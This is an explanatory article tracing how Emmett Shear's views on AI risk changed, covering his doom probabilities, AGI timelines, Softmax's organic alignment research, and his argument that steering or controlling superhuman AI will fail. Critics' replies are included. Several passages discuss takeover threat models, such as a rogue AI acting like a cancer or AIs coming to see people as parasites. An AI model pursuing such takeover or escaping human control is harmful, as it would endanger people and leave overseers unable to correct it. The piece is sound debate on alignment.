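The new plan has a problem, by Shear's own reasoning. He thought that whoever first reached human-level AI would be very hard to catch, which gives every company a strong reason not to stop at the point where he wanted them to. With an earlier slowdown, companies would at least be holding back while that advantage was further away. But Shear also thought that giving up the technology altogether was impossible. He said that as long as people have laptops, someone will eventually find self-improving AI on one, and he preferred that large research organisations get there first, with others checking their work.

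### Whether "1 to 50" replaced "5 to 50"

Mercury's interviewer asked Shear how likely it was that the world would be locked into a path towards misaligned AI once self-improving AI had passed a certain threshold. Shear said it depended a lot on how we got there, and gave a range of 1 to 50 percent.

This looks like his June estimate with a lower minimum, but the question was narrower. In June he was talking about doom overall. The December question assumes that somebody has already built a self-improving AI, and it asks about lock-in, which is a step short of catastrophe. The two are related as follows, where the bar means "given that":

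P(doom) = P(built) × P(lock-in | built) × P(doom | lock-in) + P(doom by other routes)

If there were an 80 percent chance of someone building such an AI and a 90 percent chance that lock-in ends in doom (both numbers are invented), Shear's 1 to 50 percent would become 0.7 to 36 percent, before adding the risk from the other routes.

Whatever the other probabilities are, the chance of doom by this route can't be higher than the December figure. At the low end that is 1 percent, so at least 4 points of his 5 percent minimum from June would have to come from other dangers, and in the published fragments of the June podcast he describes only self-improving AI. If he meant both ranges precisely, his most optimistic estimate had fallen. The high end could have stayed at 50 percent only if he thought such an AI was almost certain to be built and lock-in was almost always fatal, or if he gave some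 weight to other dangers. But few people do this arithmetic during an interview, and "1 to 50" may just have been another way of saying he was very unsure.

He told Segan in the same interview that there was "a substantial chance, if we do it wrong, that it kills us all", giving no number and again making the risk conditional.

### Four to 40 years

Shear's 90 percent interval for general AI, counted from the interview, runs from December 2027 to December 2063. It hasn't started yet, so nothing that has happened by late 2026 can confirm it. It could still prove wrong within a year, if general AI arrives before the interval starts. A 90 percent interval usually leaves 5 percent on each side, which would put the chance of such an early arrival at 5 percent.

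That early edge looks much closer now than it did in 2023. At the time, Shear thought that ChatGPT was mostly matching patterns, and that it lacked something because it had learned from passive data instead of by acting and seeing the results. In an undated *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher describes similar gaps, writing that language models still need an extraordinary amount of data and learn only superficially after training. But the researcher is "extremely concerned" about how far the models have come, and no longer thinks these gaps limit the risk much, since models could become dangerous before they meet anyone's definition of general AI.

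### Two kinds of danger

In June 2024, Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking's *Worldviews, altruism, and embracing variance (with Emmett Shear)*, asked how society should handle the dangers of AI. Shear said that people should separate two of them. One comes from powerful new tools. He would wait for these tools to cause actual harms and then act against them, as we do with most technology, because guessing in advance usually fails.

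The other comes from self-improving AI, which he compared to a critical nuclear reaction and called "end-of-the-world dangerous" if aimed in the wrong direction. He said anyone working towards it should have to register, and somebody should test each new system to see how close it is to improving itself. He thought that point was still "quite far" off. As it came closer, he thought, the right response would probably be to slow down or stop, unless there was very good reason to believe that people understood what would happen next.

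This was the pause he had described to Mercury, now with a way to tell when to start it. He said society didn't need to decide in advance what to do on reaching the threshold. That makes registration easier to accept, but it postpones the hardest decision until little time remains to make it.

Shear also told Greenberg that he was fundamentally not a utilitarian, and he criticised people who conclude that AI risk is the most important problem and devote their lives to it. "You can't possibly know, because the world is complicated", he said. A year earlier he had ranked AI far above global warming. His later remark was about how a person should choose what to work on, so the two don't quite contradict each other, but he sounds much less sure that anyone can calculate the stakes.

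### Softmax and organic alignment

In March 2025 Shear co-founded Softmax, an AI alignment research company, with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. He had told Mercury in 2023 that he wanted a research job on something more like biology than large language models. He had also said that nobody could add alignment at the end, and that the right answer looked like a "machine bodhisattva", after the Buddhist figure who works for the good of all beings.

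Softmax calls its approach organic alignment. Softmax's *scaling alignment* defines this as individuals who depend on each other coming to share the goal of making their whole group flourish. The main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different things but both serve the animal they belong to. Shear adds that alignment is a never-ending process, as in a family, where people have to keep working at getting along.

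The company tries to reproduce this with reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards. It puts many AI agents into simple game-like worlds where they have to learn their roles from one another. If small groups learn to align, each group can act as one larger agent and learn to align with other groups, and so on until the agents are capable enough to learn to align with humans. Shear compares the plan to how language models learn from all kinds of text before training for a particular job. Softmax's agents would first face every kind of social situation, including teams that form, break up and change their rules.

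The early goals are modest. Shear would be pleased with a digital guard dog that watched his computer for scams, and he doesn't know whether an AI can ever care about people as much as a person does.

Shear now seems to think less time is left than he did before. In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, recorded in July 2025, he said that AI was already very good at reaching goals but still needed humans to notice when a goal was wrong. He expected AI to need this help for another two or three years, which would mean until 2027 or 2028.

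### Why Shear thinks control will fail

Shear thinks most AI companies treat alignment as steering, meaning that the AI follows its user's wishes or a set of written rules. He made his fullest case against this approach in November 2025 in a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*, a conversation with Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind. The transcript is in Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures*.

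Shear argues that a superhuman AI that is only a tool would be obviously dangerous if nobody could control it. If somebody could, that person would have far more power than wisdom, and Shear thinks this "ends in tears also". A mad king can do only so much damage because people eventually stop obeying him, but a perfectly steerable AI would never stop obeying. Shear compares giving such tools to everyone with handing out atomic bombs.

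If the AI is a being with experiences of its own, Shear thinks steering it without letting it steer back is slavery, and if it doesn't care about us, it is also dangerous. The only good outcome he sees is a being that does care, because it would refuse a terrible order. On Complex Systems he compared it to a soldier who obeys the chain of command out of love for the country, and would choose the country if the two conflicted.

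Softmax argues on its website that control works until the rules or the person giving the orders is wrong, which will happen more often the smarter the AI is. The company calls control a "deceptive trap" because it works best on weak AI, when people need it least.

Shear is still open to some limits on AI. On Complex Systems he said he would accept a single law that capped the power of AI tools and banned centralised systems of control over them. Yet four months later he called simply not building AI smarter than people "totally unrealistic and silly", and associated the idea with campaigners for a pause. These views are hard to reconcile, because a cap low enough to matter would have to restrain the same companies as a pause, and they would have the same reasons to resist it.

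### What critics answer

Krier thinks that even a superintelligence could remain a tool, and that seeing it as a separate being is close to a category error, since an AI that says it is hungry isn't hungry in the way a person is. Shear asked what observation would change Krier's mind. Krier had no clear answer, but he pointed out that treating a tool as a being would have downsides too. If Krier is right, the charge of slavery fails, but Shear's warning about obedient tools still stands because it doesn't depend on the AI having feelings.

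Other critics doubt that organic alignment would work. The LessWrong post *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup* asks whether the agents would really adopt cooperative values or cooperate only while it benefited them. It also notes that evolution can't design anything from the top down, so its reliance on the organic method is weak evidence that the method is best. Shear replied on X that failures of organic alignment look like cancer, while failures of control look like coups. He wrote that most cells try to stay aligned and an immune system deals with the rest, and that an AI that tried to take over everything would be a cancer.

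The author replied that this works only if defence is strong enough against attack. If one rogue AI can do more damage than a thousand loyal ones can prevent, the immune system gives a false sense of security. The analogy is also weak because a species can survive losing some animals to cancer as long as others live to breed, but humanity has no second civilisation to carry on if this one is destroyed.

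In the comments on another LessWrong post, *Alignment first, intelligence later*, one commenter wanted AI that follows a precise specification and accepts correction, and couldn't see how Softmax's simulations would produce it. Someone explaining Softmax's view agreed that they never would, and said this was intentional because any fixed description of goodness breaks down in sufficiently unfamiliar conditions. The commenter answered that an AI might both endorse its own values and accept correction.

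Another commenter wrote that human groups, which align organically, also produced Stalin and Mao, and that AIs might come to see people as parasites on the group. The worry about parasites seems to deserve the most attention, because Softmax's definition requires the members of a group to depend on each other. A liver cell can't survive outside the body, but an AI that could run its own factories and power stations wouldn't need us. Shear hopes it would recognise people as beings like itself and care about them anyway. That may be possible, but it would rely on sympathy instead of the mutual need that holds a body together.

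### The book, and where Shear parts from Yudkowsky

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Shear endorsed the book in a blurb, quoted in Doom Debates' *Ex-OpenAI CEO Says AI Labs Are Making a HUGE Mistake* (2025). He praises Yudkowsky and Soares for explaining why "our current path toward ever-more-powerful AIs is extremely dangerous", a milder claim than the book's title. The show's host, Liron Shapira, notes that Shear disagrees with them on some points. Shapira himself isn't convinced by Softmax.

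In the November conversation, Shear was asked why Yudkowsky was wrong, and he began by saying that Yudkowsky wasn't. He said that if people build a superhuman tool and try to control it by steering, "everyone will die." He added that the book covers in less detail the case where control succeeds, which he considers just as deadly.

They disagree about whether there is another way. According to Shear, Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that truly cared about people would solve the problem in theory, but thinks Softmax has no chance of building one. Shear thinks it can be done, but concedes that Yudkowsky "could be right".

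"Everyone will die" applies only if people build that kind of AI, though it sounds far more certain than "between 5 and 50". Taken literally, it means the chance of doom is at least as high as the chance that people build it. Shear could then keep his old maximum of 50 percent only if he thought there was no more than a 50 percent chance that they will. He didn't say how likely he thought they were to build it.

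Shear appears to have given no new probability of doom since December 2023. No 2026 statement by him about AI risk has been found, nor has any later comment on the 2023 clip.
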